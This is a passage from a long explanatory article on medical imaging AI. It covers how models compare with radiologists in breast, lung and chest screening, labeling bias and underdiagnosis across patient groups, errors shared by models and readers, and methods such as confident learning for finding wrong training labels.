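DeepHealth had one of the best entries in this challenge, and its later model beat five specialists. The later model was probably better than the challenge entry, but the five specialists also performed worse than the challenge's radiologists. In its own test, the later model had 89.6% specificity at 85.5% sensitivity, almost the same as the American radiologists in the challenge. The two tests used different mammograms, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model may be about as good as radiologists in their normal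 work and better than radiologists in a laboratory test.

Verification bias also favored the radiologists in the challenge. Their recalls had led to most of the biopsies, and 12 months is too short for many missed cancers to be diagnosed. To match the radiologists' sensitivity, a model needed a threshold low enough to catch the cancers they had flagged, which caused more false alarms. With longer follow-up, the radiologists' measured sensitivity would fall, so the models could match it with higher thresholds. The gap would probably narrow, but the published results don't show by how much.

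### Google's system in British screening

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney and colleagues at Google, 2020) reports a system that read British and American mammograms more accurately than radiologists. In a separate test, it outscored all six participating radiologists. Its training labels also came from biopsies and follow-up. Lotter and colleagues note that it worked at an American site after training on British data.

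Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an updated version on mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity depended heavily on which cancers counted:

| Cancers | Number | Flagged by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
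| Interval cancers | 336 | 25.0% |
| Detected at the next screening, about three years later | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The first human reader's sensitivity for all these cancers was 43.7%, and the reader's specificity was slightly higher than the system's (95.2% against 94.3%). The system was probably better at distinguishing cancers from other cases, not just using a lower threshold. It found about 208 more cancers than the reader and raised about 1,030 more false alarms, so about 17% of its extra recalls were cancers, compared with 14% of the reader's own recalls. Lowering a threshold normally adds cases that are less likely to be cancer than the ones already flagged. The system had this lead even though the first reader's recalls had helped decide who got a biopsy.

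Some of the system's early detections were luck. It flagged 5.7% of healthy women, so it would flag about the same share of future cancers by chance. Among the flagged cancers whose location the researchers could check, it had marked the right spot in 58% of interval cancers and 53% of those found at the next screening.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 London screening sites without affecting anyone's care. Using thresholds based on older mammograms, it flagged 11% to 12% of women in the first weeks, while the first readers recalled 4% to 5%. Newer X-ray machines and changes in the readers' habits contributed to the gap, and the team had to raise the thresholds. Researchers who test a model on old images can set its threshold afterward to match the readers', but a hospital has to choose a threshold before it knows the outcomes.

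### When readers overrule a correct alarm

British programs have two people read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements. Warren and colleagues tested Google's system as a replacement for the second reader, using the records of 45,602 women. In disputed cases, 22 readers working in pairs made the final decisions.

| Share of cancers flagged | Two human readers | One reader and the system |
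|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before the final decision | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-screening cancers, before | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-screening cancers, after | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The pairs of reviewers rejected most of the system's early detections. They overruled 93 correct alarms, 80 of them for women whose cancers surfaced only later. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the system and 48.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

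The readers often had good reasons to overrule the system. Their reviews raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared thousands of healthy women further tests. Of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the system had marked the wrong place in 36. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the readers still dismissed the mark. In about two-thirds of the overruled cases with earlier mammograms available, readers said those images had influenced their decision. A slow-growing cancer may have looked harmless because it had hardly changed.

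### The MASAI trial

A randomized trial avoids part of the verification problem, because random assignment makes the groups of women similar and each group gets its own readings and biopsies. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Sweden's MASAI trial was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported any results when its final results appeared in early 2026.

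The trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each examination from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The radiologists made the decisions, so the trial compares two screening procedures rather than a model with a radiologist. Published accounts of the trial focus on how the examinations were read, not on the labels used to train the program.

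Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is less certain, since the margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but the researchers did not test that difference for significance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

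The rates imply that the AI group had about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, compared with about 262 and 93 in the standard group. AI support found about 76 more cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial's published follow-up can't distinguish between these possibilities.

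The same numbers show verification bias inside the trial. The AI group had about 420 known cancers and the standard group had 355, although random assignment should have given them similar numbers. Some of the difference may be chance, but the standard group probably had dozens of cancers that no one had found yet. If it also had 420, its sensitivity was about 62%, not 73.8%.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past screening examinations, in which a commercial model had an AUC of 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers together. If radiologists read only the examinations that the model rated high-risk, they could do about 70% less reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers detected at screening. That estimate leaves out any cancers that the model detected but the original readers missed, so the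 net loss of detected cancers might be smaller.

### Lung cancer on CT scans

Missing a lung cancer can be especially harmful. *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening* cites an earlier study in which 44 people had lung cancers that surfaced between yearly CT screenings. Of these cancers, 32 were at an advanced stage, and 37 of the patients died of the disease. The patients were in the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study of people at high risk. Its records link CT scans to later diagnoses, so researchers use them to train and test models.

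Ardila and colleagues (2019) at Google used this trial to build a model that predicts lung cancer from a patient's current and earlier CT scans. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Refining Lung Cancer Screening*, a review, describes it as a three-dimensional network, which analyzes the whole scan and not one slice at a time. Its cancer labels came from the trial's confirmed diagnoses. When only one scan was available, the model outscored all six radiologists in the comparison. When the radiologists could also see an earlier scan, they did about as well as the model. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from the radiologists not having an earlier scan, which they normally use.

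Later lung studies often compare models with guidelines instead of individual readers. Landy, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of a Deep Learning Model for Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Images*, adjusted a model to predict which people with lung nodules would have a cancer diagnosis at their next yearly screening. On 10,831 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, the model predicted these diagnoses better than the American College of Radiology's guidelines did. The result could help doctors decide who can safely wait two years for another scan, but it doesn't show that the model detects nodules radiologists miss.

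### 209 cancers in half a million chest X-rays

*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a study that looked for lung cancer in people having chest X-rays for any reason, such as an injury. Between January 2025 and August 2026, commercial software analyzed 494,688 X-rays at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an outside panel also reviewed those the software had flagged. They selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up, and CT scans, biopsies and other tests led to 209 new cancer diagnoses.

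About one in 20 of the selected examinations led to a diagnosis. Almost half of the patients with enough data were younger than 55 or older than 75, outside the age limits of the Czech lung screening program. The software may therefore help find cancers in people the program would not invite.

Every patient had an AI-supported reading, so the results don't show how many of the 209 cancers the radiologists would have found without the software. Only people with suspicious X-rays had further tests, so the number of cancers everyone missed is also unknown. If 100 other cancers went unnoticed, the software and radiologists together found 68% of the total, and if 400 did, they found 34%. Researchers could narrow that range by checking cancer registries over the next few years for diagnoses among patients whose X-rays had raised no suspicion.

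## Errors that all readers share

Comparing readers' answers can't reveal a mistake they all make, and many conditions have no biopsy that would reveal it. Researchers then need another source of information, such as the patient's own report of pain or a different kind of scan. Unequal results between groups of patients can also point to a shared error, but they are much harder to interpret.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

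Radiologists commonly grade osteoarthritis in knee X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from studies of white British patients in the 1950s. Many people with a low grade have severe pain. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, which has led researchers to look for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

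In 2021, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other universities tested whether knee X-rays showed a cause of pain that the radiologists' grade left out. They had X-rays of 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. These people had also rated the pain in each knee on a questionnaire scored from 0 (worst) to 100. The researchers trained a network to predict the pain score from the X-ray. To help it learn what matters in a knee, they also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features. They then tested it on the 1,295 people they had kept out of training.

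Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. The researchers then calculated how large the gap would be between patients with equally severe disease, using two measures of severity:

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

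More careful grading would not have closed this gap, because even a radiologist or panel applying the scale perfectly would leave out whatever the network found. It may be unfair to call this an error, since the scale is meant to grade osteoarthritis, not to predict pain. But patients with higher grades are more likely to get knee replacements. In a simulation that replaced the grade with the network's prediction and kept the number of severe knees the same, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery rose from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether those patients would benefit.

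The network's advantage could have other explanations. Rounding its predictions to a five-step grade made little difference, so their finer scale explains little of the advantage. More worryingly, the network may have recognized the patients' race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which networks identified race from medical scans, which radiologists don't seem able to do. A network could then predict more pain for every Black patient, which would shrink the gap without finding any damage.

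The researchers found that the predictions still tracked pain after adjusting for race, income and education. The network had therefore learned more than race, but race could still account for some of the 43%. In a more informative experiment, they trained a network on no Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about 20% of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The mixed groups may have helped because they included kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or because they let the network use race as a shortcut.

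An MRI shows more detail than an X-ray, but it did not help the readers much. For the 22% of observations that came with an MRI, radiologists' scores of the MRI explained 2% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 52% for the network's reading of the X-ray. The network still left most of the variation in pain scores unexplained, accounting for 16% compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using.

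### Swelling that a flat photograph does not show

Retina specialists have a similar problem with macular edema, a swelling that can threaten sight. In a flat photograph, they have to infer the swelling from hard exudates near the center. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a cross-sectional scan of the retina, measures the thickness directly. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which only 42% of patients with hard exudates had edema on OCT, and another in which a third of the eyes with edema had no such signs in the photograph.

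Varadarajan and colleagues trained a model on 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok. Each label came from an OCT scan of the same eye, on which a person had measured the thickness at the center of the retina. A thickness of at least 250 micrometers counted as edema. The model then saw only photographs, as did the three retina specialists in the first test and the EyePACS graders in the second:

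| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thailand, 1,033 photographs** | | | | |
| Model | 85% | 80% | 61% | 93% |
| Specialist 1 | 84% | 45% | 37% | 88% |
| Specialist 2 | 85% | 45% | 36% | 89% |
| Specialist 3 | 82% | 50% | 38% | 88% |
| **United States, 990 photographs** | | | | |
| Model | 57% | 91% | 35% | 96% |
| EyePACS graders | 55% | 79% | 18% | 95% |

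The two predictive values are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. In 1,000 photographs like the Thai ones, 272 would show eyes with edema. The model would find about 231 of them with 146 false alarms, while the first specialist would find about 228 with 400 false alarms. When the team instead set the model to match the specialists' specificity, the model's sensitivity was 96%.

The values for the American photographs are lower partly because only 7.8% of those eyes met a stricter definition of edema. EyePACS graders also supplied most of the labels for the retinopathy model of Krause and colleagues, so this is a rare test of how well those graders identify edema, measured against a better reference.

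The three specialists have almost identical scores, as expected if they all follow the same rule. A majority vote would probably have scored about the same, and researchers who used the specialists as the reference would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. The first specialist would flag about 629 of the 1,000 photographs and the model only 377. Measured against that specialist's answers, the model's sensitivity could be at most 60% (377 of 629), even though the model is far more accurate than the specialist. A model that copied the exudate rule would have a sensitivity close to 100%.

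This model outperformed people who read the same photographs, but it did not outperform its labelers, whose labels came from a scan that shows the swelling. It used information in the photographs that the exudate rule ignores, most of it near the center of the retina. A model given only a small circle around the center had an AUC above 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the whole photograph.

The specialists also used a rule that predates the current drug treatment for edema, and in a clinic they could order an OCT scan. The result therefore reflects the rule more than the specialists' skill.

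### Disease missed more often in some groups

Underdiagnosis may be another error that readers share, though no scan or questionnaire revealed it. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on report-derived labels from CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, MIMIC-CXR and all three combined (707,626 X-rays). They measured how often a model predicted "no finding" for patients whose labels listed a disease.

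Models trained on MIMIC-CXR missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. CheXpert showed a similar pattern for sex and age. Models trained on ChestX-ray14 instead missed disease most often in men and people over 80, but some groups in that dataset were very small.

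The groups in which the models missed more disease generally had fewer false alarms. Random errors would have increased both, so the models were biased toward predicting "healthy" for these groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the models learned this bias from their labels. The labels came from doctors' reports, and doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups. The program that extracted the labels might also have been less accurate for some patients.

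### Biased labels, or different rates of disease?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not identify the cause. The groups differed in age and in how common disease was, and the original researchers had used one threshold for everyone. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40.

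Different rates of disease can produce the pattern without any wrong labels. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of white patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients' are labeled with pleural effusion. Suppose a faint haze is three times as common in X-rays with an effusion as in those without one. A white patient with the haze then has a 53% chance of having an effusion, and a Black patient has a 36% chance. If a model can tell the groups apart and flags effusions with a probability above 50%, it will flag the white patient and not the Black patient. Models may well be able to tell the groups apart, since *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease models for X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images all encode information about patients' age, race and sex.

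However, the 16% also comes from radiology reports. If radiologists overlook effusions in Black patients, the true rate is higher and the model has learned part of their mistake. A lower disease rate and biased labels would each lower the model's scores for Black patients, so the pattern of errors isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

Bernhardt and colleagues' main objection concerns the test labels, which came from the same reports as the training labels. As an example, take a group of 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, in which the reports miss 20 of the sick:

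| | Sick patients the model really misses | Measured misses | Measured false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the reports | 20 of 100 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 120 |
| Perfect model | 0 of 100 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 120 |

If the test labels share the bias of the training labels, a model that has learned the bias looks perfect, while a model that reads every image correctly seems to raise false alarms in this group. Researchers can interpret the measured gaps as missed disease only if they assume that the test labels are right. But the training labels came at random from the same pool, so they would also be right, and the models could not have learned the bias from them.

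Experiments on image segmentation have found the same problem. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls it a "biased ruler" and reports that training on biased labels widened the gap between age groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looked for label bias by comparing the labels with a model's predictions, but this underestimated severe bias because the model had learned it.

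In a second comment on the chest X-ray study, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also called for accounting for other differences between the groups. According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied that they accepted several of the points, including those about disease rates, biased training data and the labeling program. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such models on patients. In the original paper, they had also argued that missing more disease in one group harms its members even if this happens because disease is less common in that group.

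Glocker and colleagues later tested part of the objection. They resampled the test sets from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR to balance race, age and rates of disease, and the gaps shrank but did not disappear. Differences between the groups explain some of the original result. Biased labels could explain the rest, but this test can't settle that, because it used the same report-derived labels to balance the rates of disease. Checking the labels against CT scans or later diagnoses for a sample of patients in each group could settle it.

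Bernhardt and colleagues recommend relabeling the images. New readers who don't know a patient's race or insurance might avoid errors caused by that knowledge, but they would probably repeat errors that come from the image itself.

### More accurate than every reader, with the same blind spot

A model can make fewer mistakes than any of its labelers and still do worse than they do on the images they usually misread. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a faint sign of disease that each reader recognizes only 30% of the time. On the other 950, each reader is right 85% of the time and the errors are random. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of X-ray gives these results:

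| | Right on the 950 ordinary X-rays | Right on the 50 with the faint sign | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader | 808 | 15 | 82% |
| Model | 950 | 0 | 95% |

The model beats every reader by about 13 points, but it always makes a mistake that they make only most of the time. A lower threshold could still catch all 50 of these cases, as one probably did for the faint microaneurysms in Krause and colleagues' retinal test. To find that threshold, the developer needs correct labels for some of the cases, but a majority vote of the readers would label them healthy.

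In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their reports, with three radiologists on the 666 images in CheXpert's test set. The model was at least as accurate as the radiologists at detecting enlarged cardiomediastinum, pleural effusion and lung opacity, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But for all three findings, the difference in missed disease between groups, such as Black and white patients, was larger for the model than for the radiologists.

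CheXzero could have learned this from the reports, as in the example, but the study does not establish the cause. The model also encoded patients' age, sex and race better than radiologists could judge them from the X-rays, so it could have learned to predict less disease in some groups.

The size of the gaps is uncertain too. If Black patients make up the same share of the 666 test images as of the whole CheXpert collection, they account for only about 36 of them, and not all of those show disease. The paper's p-values, some below 10<sup>−200</sup>, are far too small for a test of this size. They probably come from comparing many resampled versions of the same data, which makes chance differences look certain.

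### Do models and readers fail on the same images?

Checking whether a model and readers get the same images wrong gives more direct evidence of a shared error than gaps between groups do. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network to sort close-up photographs of skin lesions into eight categories. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have all been wrong on at most three images.

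Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of those images and 80 that every network had classified correctly:

| | Every network wrong | Every network right |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' accuracy | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Dermatologists' agreement with each other (kappa) | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Melanomas recognized by most dermatologists | 53% | 90% |

The networks probably did not learn these errors from dermatologists. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 difficult images, and 245 of those labels came from examining tissue under a microscope. Much of the overlap in errors must come from the images themselves, some of which were blurred. The dermatologists also agreed with each other less on the difficult images, which means that many of their errors were not shared by the whole group. A majority of them still recognized 31 of the 58 melanomas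 that every network missed. Comparing the difficult images with those that every network got right exaggerates the contrast a little, because the latter are easier than average.

The software's errors also overlapped with radiologists' errors in a 2026 study of neck fractures on CT scans, *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*. Two radiologists disagreed on 25 of about 325 scans. The software was wrong on 10 of those 25 (40%), but on only about 6% of the rest. It was still right on 15 of the disputed scans, slightly more than the radiologists, who were right on 12 and 13.

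Other models seem to make different mistakes from radiologists. *ReXVQA* (2025) compared eight AI models with three radiologists on questions about chest X-rays. The radiologists agreed strongly with each other, but their kappas with the models were typically only 0.3 to 0.5, even though some models were about as accurate. When accuracy is similar, this gap means that the radiologists shared more errors with each other than with the models. Some of these shared errors may have been correct answers to questions that the benchmark itself got wrong.

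None of these three studies isolates errors that a model learned from its labelers. To do that, researchers would need a model trained on readers' labels, a reference standard that doesn't depend on the image, and new images read by both the labelers and equally skilled readers who had labeled none of the training data. If the model repeated the labelers' mistakes more often than the other readers' mistakes, it probably learned them from the labelers. This test would still miss errors that both groups make.

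*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require developers to report whether a model and clinicians fail on the same cases. It cites evidence from mammography that lesions hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. A hospital that relies on a radiologist to check a model needs to know how often both miss the same cancers. If each misses 10% of cancers and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of cancers. If the radiologist also misses half of the cancers the model misses, both will miss 5%.

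## Finding wrong labels with the models trained on them

A model that has averaged out its labelers' random errors will disagree with some of its own training labels, and many of those labels will be wrong. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports this in a network trained on about 13,300 chest X-rays, 12.7% of them mislabeled. Measured against the labels it was trained on, the network's AUC was 0.90 on the correctly labeled X-rays and 0.33, worse than guessing, on the mislabeled ones. Because each wrong yes-or-no label was the opposite of the truth, the AUC on the mislabeled X-rays was 0.67 against the correct labels, so the network leaned toward the right answers even though it had trained on the wrong ones.

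Networks can also memorize wrong labels. In the same study, an ordinary network trained on everyday photographs with 15% of the labels wrong reproduced 45.5% of those wrong labels. Developers therefore often look for wrong labels using predictions from a network that did not train on the image in question, as the winners of the PANDA challenge did with prostate biopsies.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a general procedure that works with any model that outputs probabilities:

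1. Split the images into four parts and predict the labels of each part with a network trained on the other three.
2. For each label, take all the images that carry it and average the probability that the networks gave to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count the suspected swaps in a table. If an image labeled "healthy" has a probability of pneumonia at or above the pneumonia threshold, it counts as "labeled healthy, probably pneumonia". If an image reaches several thresholds, the most probable of those labels counts. If it reaches none, it stays out of the table.
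4. Rank the suspects by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the best alternative, then remove the labels or have someone check them.

The separate thresholds matter for uncommon diseases, to which networks often give low probabilities. Suppose a network gives X-rays labeled "pneumonia" an average pneumonia probability of 40%, and those labeled "healthy" an average healthy probability of 90%. It gives one X-ray labeled "healthy" a 45% chance of pneumonia and a 55% chance of being healthy. A rule that used only the most probable answer would accept the label. Confident learning flags it, because 45% is above the pneumonia average and 55% is below the healthy average.

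### How many flagged labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues tested the procedure on small everyday photographs whose labels they had corrupted on purpose. With 20% of the labels wrong, the standard version found 86% of the errors, and 67% of the labels it flagged were truly wrong. With 40% wrong, the figures were 91% and 78%. For 1,000 images, that works out as follows:

| Wrong labels | Labels flagged | Flagged and truly wrong | Flagged but correct | Wrong labels missed |
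|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 257 | 172 | 85 | 28 |
| 400 | 467 | 364 | 103 | 36 |

In the first row, an expert who corrected every flagged label would look at about a quarter of the images and reduce the error rate from 20% to 2.8%. Simply removing the flagged images and retraining raised the final network's accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%.

Flags are less reliable when errors are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 labels were wrong and the method kept the detection and false-alarm rates in the first row, it would flag 43 wrong labels and about 101 correct ones, so only 30% of the flags would be right. The real share might be higher, since a network trained on cleaner labels should make better predictions.

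The proofs behind the method assume that errors depend on the true answer and not on the image, which is rarely true of doctors' errors. Northcutt and colleagues had people check 500 flagged images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with their original labels and found a real problem with 58%. In some of those cases, the image fit two labels or the labels themselves overlapped, as "projectile" and "missile" do.

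Real errors are also harder to find than artificial ones. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared many methods on three non-medical photograph collections with real labeling errors. Each method flagged as many labels as there were errors, so a perfect method would have found them all. The versions of confident learning that used held-out predictions missed 17% to 66% of the errors, depending on the version and the collection.

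The worst result came from food photographs, where 18.5% of the labels were wrong. Picking labels at random would have missed 81.5% of the errors, and the standard version of confident learning missed 66%. A simpler method, which averages a network's predictions throughout training, missed 35%. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels, so their early predictions can reveal errors even in the images they are training on. This method was among the best in nearly every test Pickler and colleagues ran, and it requires training only one network.

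### Choosing which X-rays to read again

If experts can reread only some of the images, the order matters. Bernhardt and colleagues rank images by a score with two parts. The first is high when the network gives the current label a low probability. The second, which the score subtracts, is high when the network is unsure of the answer, because readers may need many attempts to settle an ambiguous image. For three X-rays labeled "healthy", the scores would be:

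| Network's probability of disease | Disagreement with the label | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

New readers then label each chosen image until one answer has more votes than any other, counting the original label as one vote. One new reading is enough to confirm a correct label if the reader agrees with it, but correcting a wrong label takes at least two, since the first only produces a tie.

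The researchers simulated this on chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14 that radiologists had relabeled for pneumonia-like opacities. They treated the radiologists' labels as the truth and labels based on the original reports as the noisy ones. For one large group of X-rays, the report-based labels did not clearly indicate whether such an opacity was present, so the researchers made noisy labels by flipping 10% of the radiologists' labels. By the paper's counts, this flipping produced about 1,250 of the 3,350 wrong labels in the full set. The ranking for X-rays left out the uncertainty term, which had made little difference.

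Choosing X-rays by the network's ranking took a third as many new readings to reach 90% correct labels as choosing them at random. The labels were 87.3% correct at the start, so this meant fixing only about a fifth of the errors, probably the most obvious ones. In 1,000 X-rays, that is 27 of 127 wrong labels. If new readings were always right, fixing them would take about 240 readings with random selection, 80 with the network's ranking, and 54 with a perfect ranking. The network's ranking therefore avoided most of the unnecessary readings, although roughly half of the labels it sent for review would have been correct.

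Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels before the training labels. In one experiment with photographs, 40% of the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image. One network was truly more accurate than another (69.9% against 65.8%), but scored lower on the noisy test labels (45.9% against 46.5%). After readers rechecked the most suspicious 20% of the test images, the better network scored higher (55.9% against 55.3%).

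The model used to choose which test labels to recheck should not be the model under test. If readers recheck only the images where a model disagrees with the reference label on a yes-or-no question, every label they change raises that model's score.

### Radiologists checking suggested labels

Another way to save experts' time is to show them a proposed label and ask whether it is right. Wei, Flanders and colleagues used this method to build REVEAL-CXR, a test set for models that interpret chest X-rays (*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, 2026). One language model extracted the abnormal findings from 13,735 radiology reports, and a second matched them to 12 labels. The researchers chose 1,000 examinations, each with at least one of these labels, and showed them to 17 chest radiologists. Three radiologists checked the labels for each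 examination without seeing the report or each other's answers, and could choose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree".

For 619 of the 1,000 examinations, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully agree with the suggested labels, so they clearly were not just accepting the suggestions. Many of the disagreements may reflect the usual difference between what a report mentions and what the image shows, and some radiologists chose "agree mostly" for findings that were merely subtle. Agreement was lowest for airspace opacity, with a kappa of 0.48 between individual radiologists and the majority, compared with about 0.75 or higher for most other findings.

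The researchers kept 200 of the 381 examinations that passed, favoring rare findings and X-rays with several findings. Excluding cases where most radiologists objected to the report-derived labels could make a model trained on such labels look more accurate than it is. The set also contains no normal X-rays, so it can't be used to measure how often a model raises false alarms on healthy people.

No radiologists labeled the same X-rays without suggestions, so the study can't show how much the suggestions swayed the radiologists who saw them. A radiologist checking a suggested "pleural effusion" may pay less attention to a nodule that wasn't suggested. In the cell-labeling project NuCLS, suggestions changed students' answers more than pathologists', so experienced radiologists may be fairly resistant to them.

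Even a moderate influence on each checker can matter after a majority vote. If three radiologists each independently accept a wrong suggestion 10% of the time, at least two of them will accept it 2.8% of the time. If the suggestion's influence raises each radiologist's rate to 30%, the wrong label will pass 21.6% of the time. Measuring this influence would require giving some radiologists the same images without suggestions, or deliberately including some wrong suggestions.

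### Whether cleaning pays

A study of thyroid ultrasound found no benefit from keeping only the more accurate labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Automatically Curated Dataset in Thyroid Nodules Classification Algorithms*, used a program that searches patients' records for images of a biopsied nodule and labels them with the biopsy result. They trained the same kind of network on three sets of images and tested it on 378 other nodules:

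| Training set | Images | Estimated accuracy of the set | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by a radiologist | 802 | | 0.643 |
| All automatically collected images | 5,228 | 83% | 0.694 |
| More accurate subset | 4,150 | 88% | 0.689 |

The difference between the last two networks was not statistically significant. By these accuracy estimates, only about 64% of the labels on the 1,078 images left out of the subset were correct, yet including those images did no measurable harm. The larger set also had more cancer images (258 versus 192), which may have offset the extra errors.

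The errors were probably milder than you would expect from the percentages. The program could mistakenly match a nodule with another nodule's biopsy result, but about 95% of the images had benign labels, so the wrong result would usually be benign too. Such mismatches are also close to random. Yang and colleagues recommend using all the data, which is reasonable for errors of this kind but may not be when doctors regularly miss the same sign.

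Methods that deal with suspect labels during training have done poorly on real medical errors. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten of them. Some discard or relabel images that the network finds hard to fit, and others change the training penalty or estimate how often labelers confuse each pair of answers. On tissue images with half the labels artificially wrong, the best method raised accuracy from 76.3% to 90.4%. The results were very different on three collections with real errors:

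| Training labels | Ordinary training | Best of the ten methods | Methods that beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community health workers' retinopathy grades | 59.4% | 55.1% | 0 |
| Retinopathy grades from a Kaggle collection | 67.2% | 67.5% | 2 |
| CheXpert's report-derived labels | 34.3% | 39.4% | 6 |

These accuracies are for the version of each network that did best on validation images with noisy labels. A developer without better labels would have to choose the same way. Four of the six gains on CheXpert were under two points, less than the variation between training runs.

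Wei and colleagues' earlier review of 60 papers recommends starting with simple measures, such as a training penalty that is less sensitive to wrong labels. A method of this kind did best of the ten methods on the health workers' grades, but ordinary training beat it by more than four points.

### Correct labels that look wrong

This failure is partly due to rare diseases. A network learns common conditions first, so a correct label for a rare one can look like a mistake. When Ma and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% of a set of skin images, one method discarded every correctly labeled example of two rare conditions early in training, and the network never learned to recognize either. On the health workers' retinal grades, the same method failed completely on severe and proliferative retinopathy, the two grades at which patients most urgently need a specialist.

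A human check before any label is changed can protect these cases. In one chest X-ray that Bernhardt and colleagues show, the network confused lung nodules with signs of pneumonia and wrongly flagged a correct label. A radiologist who looked at the image again could keep the label.

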